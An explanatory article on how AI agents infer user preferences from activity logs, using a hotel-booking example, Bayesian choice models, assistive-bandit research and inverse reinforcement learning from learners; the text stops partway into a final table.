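# Inferring what users want from their past actions: how AI agents tell exploration from deliberate choice

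## What an agent can learn from a record of past actions

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model takes a series of actions through tools on a user's behalf, such as searching a travel site, comparing prices, filling in a form and paying. Users seldom spell out everything they want, so developers let the agent fill the gaps from an interaction log, a time-stamped record of the user's earlier searches, views, purchases, edits, undos and messages. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, describe the aim as letting the same request lead to different outcomes for different users. Economists, psychologists and builders of recommender systems (software that picks which products or films to show someone) have worked for decades on inferring what people want from what they did. Agents use their methods and face many of the same difficulties.

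Suppose a travel site holds this log for one user.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 20:02 | Searches for a hotel in Porto, two nights, one guest |
| 20:04 to 20:31 | Opens the pages of nine hotels |
| 20:33 | Reopens two of them at nearly the same price, one on a quiet street and one in the centre |
| 20:38 | Books the quiet hotel |
| 12 May, 09:15 | Writes to the site's agent: "somewhere to stay in Lisbon" |

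The March actions form a session, a run of actions close together in time that serve one task. The request in May starts a new session. Its five words leave out the dates, the price, the part of town, and whether the agent should book a room or only suggest some. The log cannot supply the dates, but it does show a price the user accepted in March and the user's choice of a quiet street over the centre. An agent that ignores that choice makes the user sort through the same kind of list again, while relying on it too heavily hides the central hotels from a user who may want to walk everywhere this time.

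Users leave such things out partly because they expect the agent to remember them. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two months of Android phone records from 91 people and sorted their intents into one-off intents, recurring preferences and routines. One-off intents dominated for most users. The average user had around ten interactions that reflected a preference and three to five that reflected a routine, though some users had no clear routine.

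### Preference, intent, constraint, exploration, choice

A preference is a disposition to favour some outcomes over others on more than one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative: a person prefers one thing to another. "Likes quiet" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the alternative. The Porto booking is evidence about whether the user prefers quiet to a central location at about the same price, but it is weak evidence about whether they prefer quiet to, say, saving forty euros.

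Intent is what the user is trying to achieve in the present task. It can conflict with a standing preference, as when someone who usually wants quiet takes a room above a station to catch an early train. Intent also involves commitment, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), distinguishes an intention from a desire that is merely stronger than the others.

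An implicit constraint is a limit that the user wants respected but has not stated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user assumes the agent will keep active projects and files that have no backup. In the hotel case, the limit might be an employer's cap on room prices or the need for a lift.

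Agents break such limits easily, and the finished work may not show it. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software around a model that manages its context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Missing constraints are therefore harder to notice than a missing goal, which tends to stop the work. Some of the 73-point fall is to be expected, because every run was scored against the full list of constraints, including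 those the request never disclosed. But an agent given a five-word request also faces undisclosed constraints, and the user's log is one of the few places where it could look for them.

People explore when they act to find out what is available or what they like without committing to the option they try, as when they read restaurant reviews before ordering. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration* (Alméras, Chambon and Wyart, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants drew repeatedly from two options that produced shades of blue and orange. In one condition, they tried to draw a target colour, so each draw counted. In the other, they only had to work out which colour went with which option and report it at the end, so no draw was worth more than any other. Even in this second condition, people began by sampling the same option several times in a row before they tried the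 other, and the overall share of repeated choices was about the same in both conditions. Drawing coloured shapes is very different from browsing hotel pages, but the result suggests that a user who keeps returning to one page may still be finding out about it.

A user makes a deliberate choice when they compare options and select one they intend to keep. The Porto booking looks like one, because the user opened nine pages, narrowed them to two and paid. But even if the choice was deliberate, the click on "book" doesn't show the reason for it. The user may prefer quiet hotels to central ones. They may have wanted sleep on that trip only, because of an important meeting the next morning, in which case the click reflects an intent that ended in March. Or the central hotel may have had no lift, a constraint unrelated to noise. The booking may also have been part of the exploration, if the room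 came with free cancellation and the user reserved it as a fallback while still looking.

A single action can often be read in more than one way. *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) describes a fantasy fan who gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. The user could be tiring of fantasy, or could just rate drawing guides lower than novels. In the paper's book data, 6.3% of ratings were low ratings for a genre the user usually rated highly. After 64% of these, the user rated the same genre four or higher within the next ten interactions, compared with 78% after a high rating. A low rating was therefore some evidence that the user's taste had changed, but much weaker evidence than it first seems. On a site where people ask questions in topic communities, 12% of questions went to a community that was new to the user. Users later returned to just over half (55%) of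 those new communities, compared with 88% of the ones they had used before.

### Explicit and implicit signals

Some entries in a log are explicit signals, which the user meant as judgements, such as a like, a rating or a rejection. Others are implicit signals, which are by-products of use, such as a long view, a skip or a purchase. The Porto booking is implicit because the user wanted a bed and was not trying to tell the site anything about noise. Explicit signals usually carry more information, but Xu and colleagues note that users give few of them, so agents must rely mostly on implicit ones.

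Implicit signals can mislead an agent about both what users like and what they dislike. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (2025) lists accidental clicks, clicks on misleading headlines and clicks by users who are wandering through a site, none of which reflect liking. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that a missing interaction is a lack of evidence and need not mean dislike. In the Porto log, the agent therefore learns little from the hundreds of hotels that the user never opened and perhaps never saw. It learns much more from the central hotel, which the user opened twice and passed over. The same rule turns each kind of event into a belief, although how strongly each should count is a separate question.

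### From a choice to a belief

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and to leave mental states out of it. The simplest version of this "revealed preference" approach treats X as at least as good as Y for a person who chose X when Y was also available. Applied to a log, that is brittle, because one slip of the finger then counts as much as a considered purchase. The noisy-rational model loosens it. People choose better options more often, but not always, with a set degree of randomness:

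P(user chooses a) = exp(βu(a)) / [sum of exp(βu(b)) over all options b]

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, a number for how good it is by the user's own standards, and β sets how closely the user's choices follow utility. At β = 0 the user picks at random. As β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. The rule goes back to the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard in the 1950s, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls it the Luce-Shepard choice rule. AI researchers mostly call it Boltzmann rationality, after the physics formula of the same form.

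Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of behaviour fit this form. When a person switches a robot off, for example, the robot can treat the act as a choice of stopping over whatever it was about to do. The method needs only the set of options and a way to tell what each option means for the robot's behaviour. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to infer the user's tastes from the choice. It uses the formula to calculate how probable the observed choice would be under each set of tastes the user might have, and shifts its belief towards the tastes that make the choice more probable.

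For the Porto booking, suppose the agent starts with no idea whether the user prefers quiet or a central location, and the hotel that fits the user's preference has a utility 1 higher than the other. With β = 2, the probability of booking the quiet hotel is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) ≈ 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88 if the user prefers quiet, and 1 / 8.39 ≈ 0.12 if the user prefers a central location.

| | User prefers quiet | User prefers central |
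|---|---|---|
| Belief before the booking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of booking the quiet hotel | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Product of the two | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Belief after the booking | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Each value in the last row is a product divided by the sum of the products, 0.50. After one choice, the agent's belief that the user prefers quiet has risen from 0.50 to 0.88, and the agent would start from 0.88 when the request for Lisbon arrives.

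That is a large step for one click, and its size depends on numbers someone had to choose. With β = 1, the same booking raises the belief only to 0.73. With the original β but a starting belief of 0.20, because few of the site's customers care about noise, the agent would end at 0.65. The result also depends on which alternative the agent considers. If it compares a preference for quiet with indifference, under which either booking is equally likely, the original β and starting belief give 0.64. Because β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product, the log can't distinguish a careful chooser with a mild preference from a careless chooser with a strong one. A designer has to fix either β or the utilities before using the data to estimate the other.

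### Conditions for the rule

The 0.88 holds only for a user who knows the options, knows their own taste, and is choosing something to keep.

The calculation treated the booking as a choice between two finalists, but the user had opened nine hotels. If all nine were real options, and eight were quiet and one central, a user with no preference for quiet would still pick a quiet hotel quite often, so the agent's belief that the user prefers quiet rises only to 0.65. If one was quiet and eight were central, it rises to 0.97, with the same click and the same β. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody observes the set of options directly, the agent may get that set wrong and infer the wrong preference from a correct record. A travel site at least has a record of which pages it served, but an agent that reads only a confirmation email can't tell what the user turned down.

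Knowing the options also means having true beliefs about them. A user who booked the quiet hotel because they mistakenly thought it was next to the station has shown at most a preference for short walks, not for quiet. This is one reason many philosophers resist Samuelson's proposal. A preference is a state of mind, and the action it leads a person to choose depends on what they believe about the options.

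The formula can recover a user's utilities, u(a), only if they exist before the click, and a user who is still learning what they like has no settled utilities. If the booking was a trial or a placeholder, it would have been about as likely under either taste, so the agent's belief should stay close to 0.50.

Another, more general criticism is that a single fixed β treats every departure from the best option as random noise of the same size, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out for language models trained on human judgements. People also depart from their preferences in systematic ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preference gives the example of Erna, a guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but takes it if there is an orange beside it. No value of β produces this, because adding an option increases the formula's denominator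 and can only make the apple less likely.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that human motives do not reduce entirely to preferences or utilities. It also explains why the model is still used. One can derive the formula as the distribution that assumes the least beyond certain facts about observed behaviour, or as the behaviour of an agent for whom working out the best option takes effort. Random-utility models, in which the person picks the best option after each utility is randomly disturbed, are an established alternative in marketing research. For an agent with a short log, the rule is probably best used to show which assumptions a conclusion rests on and roughly how far one action should move a belief, not to produce precise estimates.

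### From Lumière to language models

Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, applied this kind of reasoning to office software. Its goal was to infer what an Excel user was trying to do, and whether they would welcome help, from their actions and the words of any question they typed.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers first tested whether people could infer a user's goals from the user's actions. Experts sat in a separate room, watched a user's screen without knowing the task, and typed advice that the user thought came from an experimental help system. The experts could identify goals, but they were typically unsure, and sometimes understood only after a period of confusion. Users took even bad advice seriously and began to try the features it described, and the experts read this as confirmation that they had guessed right.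 An agent that reads a log containing reactions to its own suggestions can make the same mistake.

From these sessions, the team identified several kinds of evidence. A user who opens several menus in a row is probably searching for something. A sudden pause after steady work may mean that the user is thinking, and undoing an action or closing a dialog box right after it opens suggests an unwanted effect. The team linked these observations to goals in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables in which each link carries a probability. Experts set the probabilities by hand, along with how fast an old action should lose relevance to the current goal. Since Excel reported only raw events such as mouse clicks and keystrokes, the team also wrote a small language for combining them into meaningful ones, such as "paused for at least so many seconds after scrolling". The prototype covered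 about 40 problems that Excel users run into.

The released version, the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97, covered far more goals than the prototype but relied on much less evidence. It kept no lasting profile of the user and used only the few most recent actions. It also left out the estimate of whether a user needed help, which determined when the prototype stepped in, and it showed the Bayesian results only when the user asked for assistance.

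Most of the work in building Lumière was deciding in advance which events could count as evidence, and of what. Language models remove much of that work. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that reads whatever appears on a user's screen and writes its inferences as sentences, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. From a wedding invitation in a message thread, it inferred that the user is invited to a friend's wedding (confidence 1.0) and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4). The system links each sentence to the observations behind it and revises the sentence as new observations come in.

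Nobody had to define "needs a suit" as a variable. A sentence can also include conditions, such as "prefers quiet hotels when travelling alone for work", that would have needed a new branch in a Bayesian network. But the arithmetic is no longer visible. In the hotel calculation, anyone can see which prior, β and set of options gave 0.88, whereas a language model just writes down 0.4. Such numbers need to be tested before anyone trusts them. Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people judge statements that the system had drawn from their own email. The participants rated about 76% of the statements as accurate, including all of those in which the system had the highest confidence. This is encouraging for a small study, but statements about what somebody is doing this week are easier to get right than statements about what they will want in May.

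### Where the inference goes

To use a conclusion about a user in a later session, an agent has to store it. Agent memory is what a system keeps about a user between sessions, as text, database entries or retrievable records. Today's models can read very long inputs, but putting a user's whole history into every prompt is still impractical, according to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The system therefore keeps the history outside the prompt and fetches the relevant part for each request.

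Memory systems differ mainly in how much they process a record before storing it. *APDMem* (2026) classifies them into systems that keep short facts or a user profile, systems that store past episodes and retrieve them whole, systems that link people, places and events in a graph, and systems that compress everything into summaries. For the Porto trip, an episodic system would store the session itself, with the nine pages, the two finalists and the booking. A profile system would store "prefers quiet hotels". The profile entry takes little storage and is easy to use, but it omits the comparison with the central hotel, which contains most of what an agent would need to notice that the entry was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. Storing too much turns passing remarks into durable facts about the user, while storing too little discards evidence that would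 have made sense in light of later sessions.

Kim and colleagues built a system that keeps a user profile and a separate buffer for interpretations that the evidence does not yet settle. The model uses the profile when it carries out a task, but never the buffer. "Prefers quiet to central" could stay in such a buffer with the Porto booking attached and a note of what would settle it, such as another trip where both kinds of hotel were available at a similar price. Keeping the evidence attached also helps with corrections. If the user deletes the Porto trip from their history and the system has not recorded which conclusions came from it, the preference for quiet can stay in the profile with no evidence to support it.

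## When the user is still finding out what they like

Suppose the Porto user booked the hotel because they had never stayed on a quiet street and wanted to see what it was like. The booking then shows what they were curious about, or what they expected to enjoy. They found out whether they liked it only during the stay, which the log doesn't record. Under the noisy-rational rule, a first try and a tenth visit still count as the same evidence of taste.

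*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a person who tries out different desk arrangements while a robot watches. If the robot assumes the person's choices are nearly optimal, it will conclude that they like the arrangement they have used most, even if they were only testing it. A longer record may not correct this, because a learner's mistakes are not independent. One bad experience can keep a person away from a good option for months, and the agent then counts each month of avoidance as new evidence that the person dislikes it.

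### Two logs with the same count

Suppose a user orders lunch through an agent from one of two restaurants, A and B. They pick the first at random, go back after a meal they liked, and switch after one they didn't, a strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift. The agent sees the orders but not whether the user enjoyed the food.

Suppose the log is A, B, B, B. A plain count puts B ahead by three to one. An agent that knows how this user chooses can also infer that A disappointed them, because they left after one meal, and that the first two meals from B pleased them, because they went back after each. It can't yet tell whether they liked the last meal, because they haven't ordered again.

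In the log A, A, A, B, the user chose A three times and B once, which favours A if we only count choices. But they returned to A after the first two tries and switched after the third, so A pleased them twice and then disappointed them. They have tried B once, and the log doesn't show whether they liked it.

The table compares the noisy-rational rule with the learner reading. The noisy-rational rule uses the same β and difference in utility as the Porto calculation. In the learner reading, each place has a fixed chance of pleasing the user, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. Chan and colleagues make the same assumption in their experiments.

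| Log | Meals from A | Meals from B | Noisy-rational rule | Learner reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B, B | 1 disappointing | 2 pleasing, 1 unknown | B better, 0.98 | B better, 0.90 |
| A, A, A, B | 2 pleasing, 1 disappointing | 1 unknown | A better, 0.98 | A better, 0.60 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 2 pleasing, 1 disappointing | 1 pleasing, 1 unknown | A better, 0.88 | B better, 0.60 |

Under the noisy-rational rule, each order multiplies the odds by 7.39, as the Porto booking did, so three orders against one give odds of about 55 to 1, whatever their sequence. For the learner reading of the first log, let a and b be the chances that A and B please the user. After one disappointment, a has probability density 2(1 − a), and after two pleasing meals, b has density 3b². The probability that b exceeds a is the integral of 3b²(2b − b²) from 0 to 1, which is 0.90. In the second log, nothing is known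 about B, so the probability that A is better is the average value of a after two pleasing meals and one disappointing one, which is 3/5.

In the last row, a second order from B reverses the learner reading. It shows that the first meal from B went well, even though A still leads by three orders to two. A profile entry such as "usually orders from A" would hide this.

The weak point of the learner reading is its assumption that the user switches only after a disappointment. If they left A for variety, they may have liked all three meals from A, and the belief that A is better rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The agent needs some idea of why this user switches before it can treat a switch as a sign of disappointment.

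If the user booked a hotel on a quiet street in Porto to try it out, the first evidence of whether they liked it is the next hotel they pick for themselves. If the agent books a quiet hotel in Lisbon without showing any others, it never gets that evidence.

### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues turned this situation into a mathematical problem based on the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options called arms, after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives random rewards around an average that the player doesn't know. Regret is how much less total reward the player gets than they would by always choosing the best arm. To keep regret low, the player must try each arm often enough to judge it without spending many rounds on bad ones.

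In the assistive version, a person and a robot play together. Each round has three steps:

1. The person picks an arm, using what they remember of earlier payoffs.
2. The robot sees the pick and decides which arm to pull, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the payoff. The robot never sees the payoff.

The robot learns about the payoffs only from the person's later picks. If the person already knows the best arm and only slips occasionally, the robot can pull whichever arm the person has picked most often. Its expected total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. Someone learning from payoffs alone can't do as well, because their regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Helping someone who is still learning is at least as hard as learning alone, because the person's picks can't contain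 more information about the payoffs than the payoffs themselves do.

The robot can still help if the person picks the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm. Under this fairly weak condition, some robot strategy brings the average regret per round down to zero. The robot occasionally pulls every arm, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has picked most. These extra pulls make up for a person who explores too little, and following the most frequent pick filters out their mistakes.

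Without those extra turns, the person and the robot can get stuck on the worse arm. Suppose one arm has a known payoff and the other is better but unfamiliar. A person who always picks the arm with the best average so far tries the unfamiliar one, is unlucky, and returns to the known one. A robot that copies the person's most frequent pick soon settles on the known arm too. Neither then learns anything more about the better arm, and they earn a little less than they could in every remaining round. Similarly, an agent that keeps rebooking a user's "usual" hotel could keep them from finding out that they prefer quiet hotels, if the first one they tried happened to be next to a building site.

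The person's picks must also contain at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best, where N is the number of arms and f is the allowed probability that the robot chooses the wrong one. This limit holds however the robot analyses the picks. For sixteen hotels and a 10% error rate, it is 2.6 bits.

A user who does better alone can be harder to help. Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor strategy for a person on their own because they leave even the best arm whenever it disappoints, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But when payoffs are either good or bad, the robot can infer from each pick exactly how the last pull went, and so can play as well as if it had seen every payoff. More sophisticated learners weigh the whole history and sometimes choose at random, so the robot can't trace a switch back to a particular result.

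Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, four arms, 50 rounds and payoffs of 0 or 1. They trained a robot for each learning strategy and tried each robot on people who used the other strategies. The table shows the change in total payoff compared with no robot.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows the best arm | Robot assumes "best so far, 10% at random" |
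|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far, 10% at random | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms it is unsure about, with some noise) | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index (a near-optimal strategy) | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

Win-stay, lose-shift players gained the most from a robot that correctly modeled their strategy. Their regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The near-optimal player did slightly worse with help, even when the robot modeled it correctly, which the researchers attributed to imperfect training. Across a wider set of strategies, regret with help tended to be lower when the player's early picks gave more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

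The robot that assumed the person already knew which arm was best did harm in four of the five cases. In a separate test, an observer estimated the payoffs after seeing only five picks. For three of the five learning strategies, an observer that made the same assumption rated the true payoffs as less likely than it had before seeing any picks, so an agent in that position would do better to ignore the picks.

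The researchers also tried a version in which the robot moves first, and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. The trained robot first pulled the arms about equally often so the person could learn about them. It then watched what the person chose, and finally kept to the arm it judged best. A robot trained to help someone who already knew the arms skipped the first stage.

### What a learner shows that an expert does not

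Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Most methods assume the person is an expert who already acts near-optimally. An expert at a bandit problem pulls the best arm every time, which shows that the other arms are worse but not by how much. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) showed that the choices of someone who is still learning do reveal how much worse the other arms are, because a slightly worse arm takes longer to rule out than a much worse one.

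The paper's simplest estimator applies to a learner who tries all the arms in turn and keeps an average payoff for each, with a margin of error that shrinks with each try. The learner drops an arm once its average falls more than two margins below the leader's. The observer can't see the payoffs but can see when the learner last tried each arm. The gap between an arm's average and the leader's passed two margins at about the time of its last try, so twice the margin at that point is a good estimate of how much worse the arm is.

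With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a game of T rounds, the usual margin after n tries is the square root of 2 ln(T)/n. An arm that the learner drops after n tries is worse than the best one by about twice this margin. In a game of 10,000 rounds, that gap is about 0.61 for an arm dropped after 200 tries and about 0.30 for one dropped after 800. Guo and colleagues extended the idea to learners who mix exploring with using the best arm throughout. They also showed that an estimate based only on the total number of tries doesn't settle on the right answer, however long the record, so the observer has to use the timing of the tries.

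The accuracy of any method depends on how much the learner explores. If the learner tries an arm n times on average, the worst-case error of any estimate is at least of order 1/√n, and the estimators come close to this limit. But an efficient learner rarely tries bad arms, and the number of those tries grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million only doubles those tries, which cuts the smallest possible error by about 30%. The observer therefore learns most from people who explore more than is good for them. In simulations with two arms, doubling the learner's regret roughly halved the mean squared error of the estimate.

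A learner's exploration helps an observer only if the learner reacts to what they find. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of a learner who tries arms at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the best. How long this learner keeps trying an arm doesn't depend on how bad it is, so the observer can tell which arm is best but not by how much. The observer also needs to know the learner's algorithm to use the estimators. If only the scale of the margin of error is unknown, the observer can still compare arms, for example by finding that one is twice as far behind the best as another.

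In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) instead infer what the learner currently believes about the arms. What a user believes about an option can differ from how much they would like it. A user who had one bad night in an excellent hotel believes that it is poor, and that belief will guide their next booking, even though they might enjoy another stay. Petriconi and colleagues need only rough knowledge of the learner's algorithm, but they do need a good estimate of how likely the learner is to pick each arm at a given time. In their simulations, they estimated these probabilities from batches of 500 to 2,000 picks during which the learner did not update. Once the learner settles on one arm, many different beliefs produce almost the same behaviour, so a small error in the estimated probabilities becomes a large error in the inferred belief.

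Other researchers have applied the idea to tasks with many steps. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) give the example of a driver learning a new circuit. An observer of the early laps sees the driver get into dangerous situations and learn to avoid them, while an expert may never go near them. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues assumed that the learner improves at every step. Ramponi and colleagues assume only that the learner follows the gradient, the direction of change that looks best given their current behaviour, even if a step sometimes makes things worse.

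The observer describes the learner's behaviour at time t by a set of numbers θₜ, and looks for the reward weights ω that best explain the changes in it. That means making this sum as small as possible:

sum over t of ‖(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) − αₜGₜω‖²

Here αₜ is the size of the learner's step, and Gₜ describes how a small change in behaviour would affect each feature of the outcome. The weights measure how much the learner cares about each feature. In a simulated grid with five kinds of area, the method recovered the weights of learners that used four different algorithms, including some that do not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one of the four and needed more learning steps on two others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) builds on this approach and tests it on simple motion planning.

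### Getting the learner wrong

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) begins with a person who presses one of two buttons and receives either an apple or a banana. The observer sees which fruit came out, but doesn't know which one the person likes. Suppose the buttons have no effect on the fruit. Someone who knows this presses them at random, so their choices reveal nothing about their taste. Someone who is still learning how the buttons work does reveal their taste, because after pressing a button and getting an apple, they lean towards the same button if they like apples and towards the other if they like bananas.

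The main experiments used a grid of 25 squares with a hole and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. That gave 25 possible combinations of reward values, so the observer began by giving the true one a probability of 4%. An observer that wrongly took the simulated learner's behaviour to be fixed still gave the true combination barely more than 4% after all 181 of the learner's attempts. An observer that made the opposite mistake, treating someone with fixed behaviour as a learner, did about as badly.

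When the observer assumed a learner was an expert, its inferences were worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the learner settled down. Giles and Chan see this as support for the common research practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. Most agents have no separate rehearsal to leave out. Their logs include a user's first weeks with a new service, and a new user's log contains nothing else.

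The observer did much better when it knew that the person was learning, even if it had a detail of the learning wrong, than when it assumed fixed behaviour. Giles and Chan varied a parameter, from 0 to 1, that sets how much the learner relies on the full result of an attempt rather than on earlier estimates. When the learner's true value was 0.5, the observer gave the true combination a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. Only the largest mismatches between the assumed and true values led to results as bad as those from assuming fixed behaviour.

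This is encouraging, but it covers only errors within one family of learners. Chan and colleagues tested their robots with people who used a different strategy altogether, and there a wrong model of learning could do harm. One simulated person picked at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the best arm so far. Only the robot built for that strategy helped this person. Every other robot made things worse, and the one that assumed the person already knew what they liked was the worst. The robot built for this person, however, helped all four imperfect learners. A rough model of a fairly simple learner may therefore be a safer default than a sophisticated one.

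Learners are not always more informative than experts. In the grid experiment, the learner revealed more than the person with fixed behaviour when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less when choices were precise (β = 10).

### Goals and ways of choosing

All of these methods assume something about how people learn. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

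In the lunch example, a contrarian user who goes back to places that disappointed them and leaves places that pleased them could produce exactly the same logs as a user who repeats what pleased them. If the observer assumes the user is contrarian, the probability that B is better after the orders A, B, B, B is 0.10 instead of 0.90. Further orders don't help the observer tell which kind of user it is, because every order fits both. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

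An observer can't rule out the contrarian just by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Turning a sensible pair into its contrarian opposite takes little more than two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just acts as they do, or that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they did at each moment.

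A realistic account, by contrast, has to be long because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A description of what those people wanted would have to separate the influence of the digits from their taste for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they argue only informally that the realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones, but they prove their result about opposite goals for any reasonable programming language.

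People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observed behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they define what counts as a sensible way to pursue a goal. They hoped that a few such assumptions, combined with data, would be enough to infer what people want.

Research on users who are still learning their preferences gives that hope some support. The modest assumption that people tend to return to what pleased them is enough to rule out a contrarian user, who would do the opposite. If the user also picks the best option so far more often than any other, the assistive bandit problem has a solution. When the user's learning algorithm is specified, Guo and colleagues can estimate how much the options differ in value.

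The log cannot confirm these assumptions, but other evidence can make them more or less believable. In a laboratory where the experimenter sets the payoffs, one can check whether people go back to the options that paid well, assuming they prefer more money to less. Guo and colleagues estimate only the differences between options, and their method needs the value of the best option as an input. An agent with the same kind of evidence could learn that a user much prefers quiet hotels to central ones without learning whether the user enjoys either.

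### From bandits to language-model agents

Many agents suggest an option and wait for the user to accept or reject it. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies this case with a user who is still learning what they like. The user estimates how good each option is, with a margin of error, and rejects a suggestion only if another option is clearly better, meaning that the two ranges don't overlap. In this model the agent therefore learns more from a rejection, which means that the user has already found something better, than from an acceptance, which means little more than that the suggestion might be good.

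The system also needs far more data than it would if it could observe how satisfied the user was. The number of suggestions needed to identify the best option with an error probability of δ grows in proportion to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). Reducing the error from 5% to 1% therefore takes about five times as many suggestions, instead of about one and a half times as many. Yao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

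The main obstacle to using these methods directly is the amount of data they need. The estimators rely on hundreds of tries per option, but a traveller may book four hotels a year. Lunch orders, music and suggested edits to a document come closer to that number. Grouping options can also help. Yao and colleagues interpret each arm as a category of items, which would let an agent collect evidence about "quiet hotels" faster than about any single hotel. But a stay in a quiet hotel may disappoint for reasons unrelated to the quiet, so the agent has to decide which feature was responsible.

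The simulated users are also much simpler than real ones. They face the same options in every round and have no budget, companions or deadlines. Chan and colleagues list the unchanging setting and the artificial strategies among the main limits of their work. Giles and Chan do not settle whether their model suits human learning.

A language-model agent has one advantage over the observers in these papers, who never learn whether the person was pleased. A real log may contain a review, a refund request or a message like "never again". One such remark can settle what the formal methods need many choices to infer. This still assumes that people usually mean what they write, but that is one of the safer assumptions.

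Research on language models has only begun to deal with users who are still learning what they like. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) takes the revealed-preference approach, so it looks for preferences the user already has. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally draw out unstated preferences in conversation, though results varied widely between tasks. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) comes closer, with an assistant that helps people work out what they want by showing them possibilities. However, its formal model assumes that people never abandon or go back on an intent once they have discovered it, while a user who orders A, A, A, B may be doing so.

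The method of keeping and reading the log carries over most easily. An agent can store choices in order instead of as totals, mark the result of the latest one as not yet known, and record which alternatives the user has tried. For the Porto user, the agent would add a note to the booking that the result of the stay is unknown and that the log contains no stay in a central hotel for comparison.

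## Grading the events in an activity log

The Porto calculation had one event and two possible tastes. A real log holds thousands of events of different kinds, and most of them fit several explanations. To turn such a log into claims about the user, and to grade how well the log supports each claim, an agent can work in four steps:

1. Write down several readings of each event. Someone who saves a video of a rooftop in Lisbon may be planning a trip, may like rooftop bars, or may just collect city views.
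2. Give each reading a confidence, based on that event alone.
3. Look through the rest of the log for independent events that support or contradict each reading.
4. Drop the readings that have too little support, but keep the events, because later ones may revive a reading.

A system that records only one interpretation of each event will tend to find support for it and never test the others. Independence matters in the third step because three visits to the same hotel page within ten minutes probably have a single cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

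### What each kind of event can show

| Event | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
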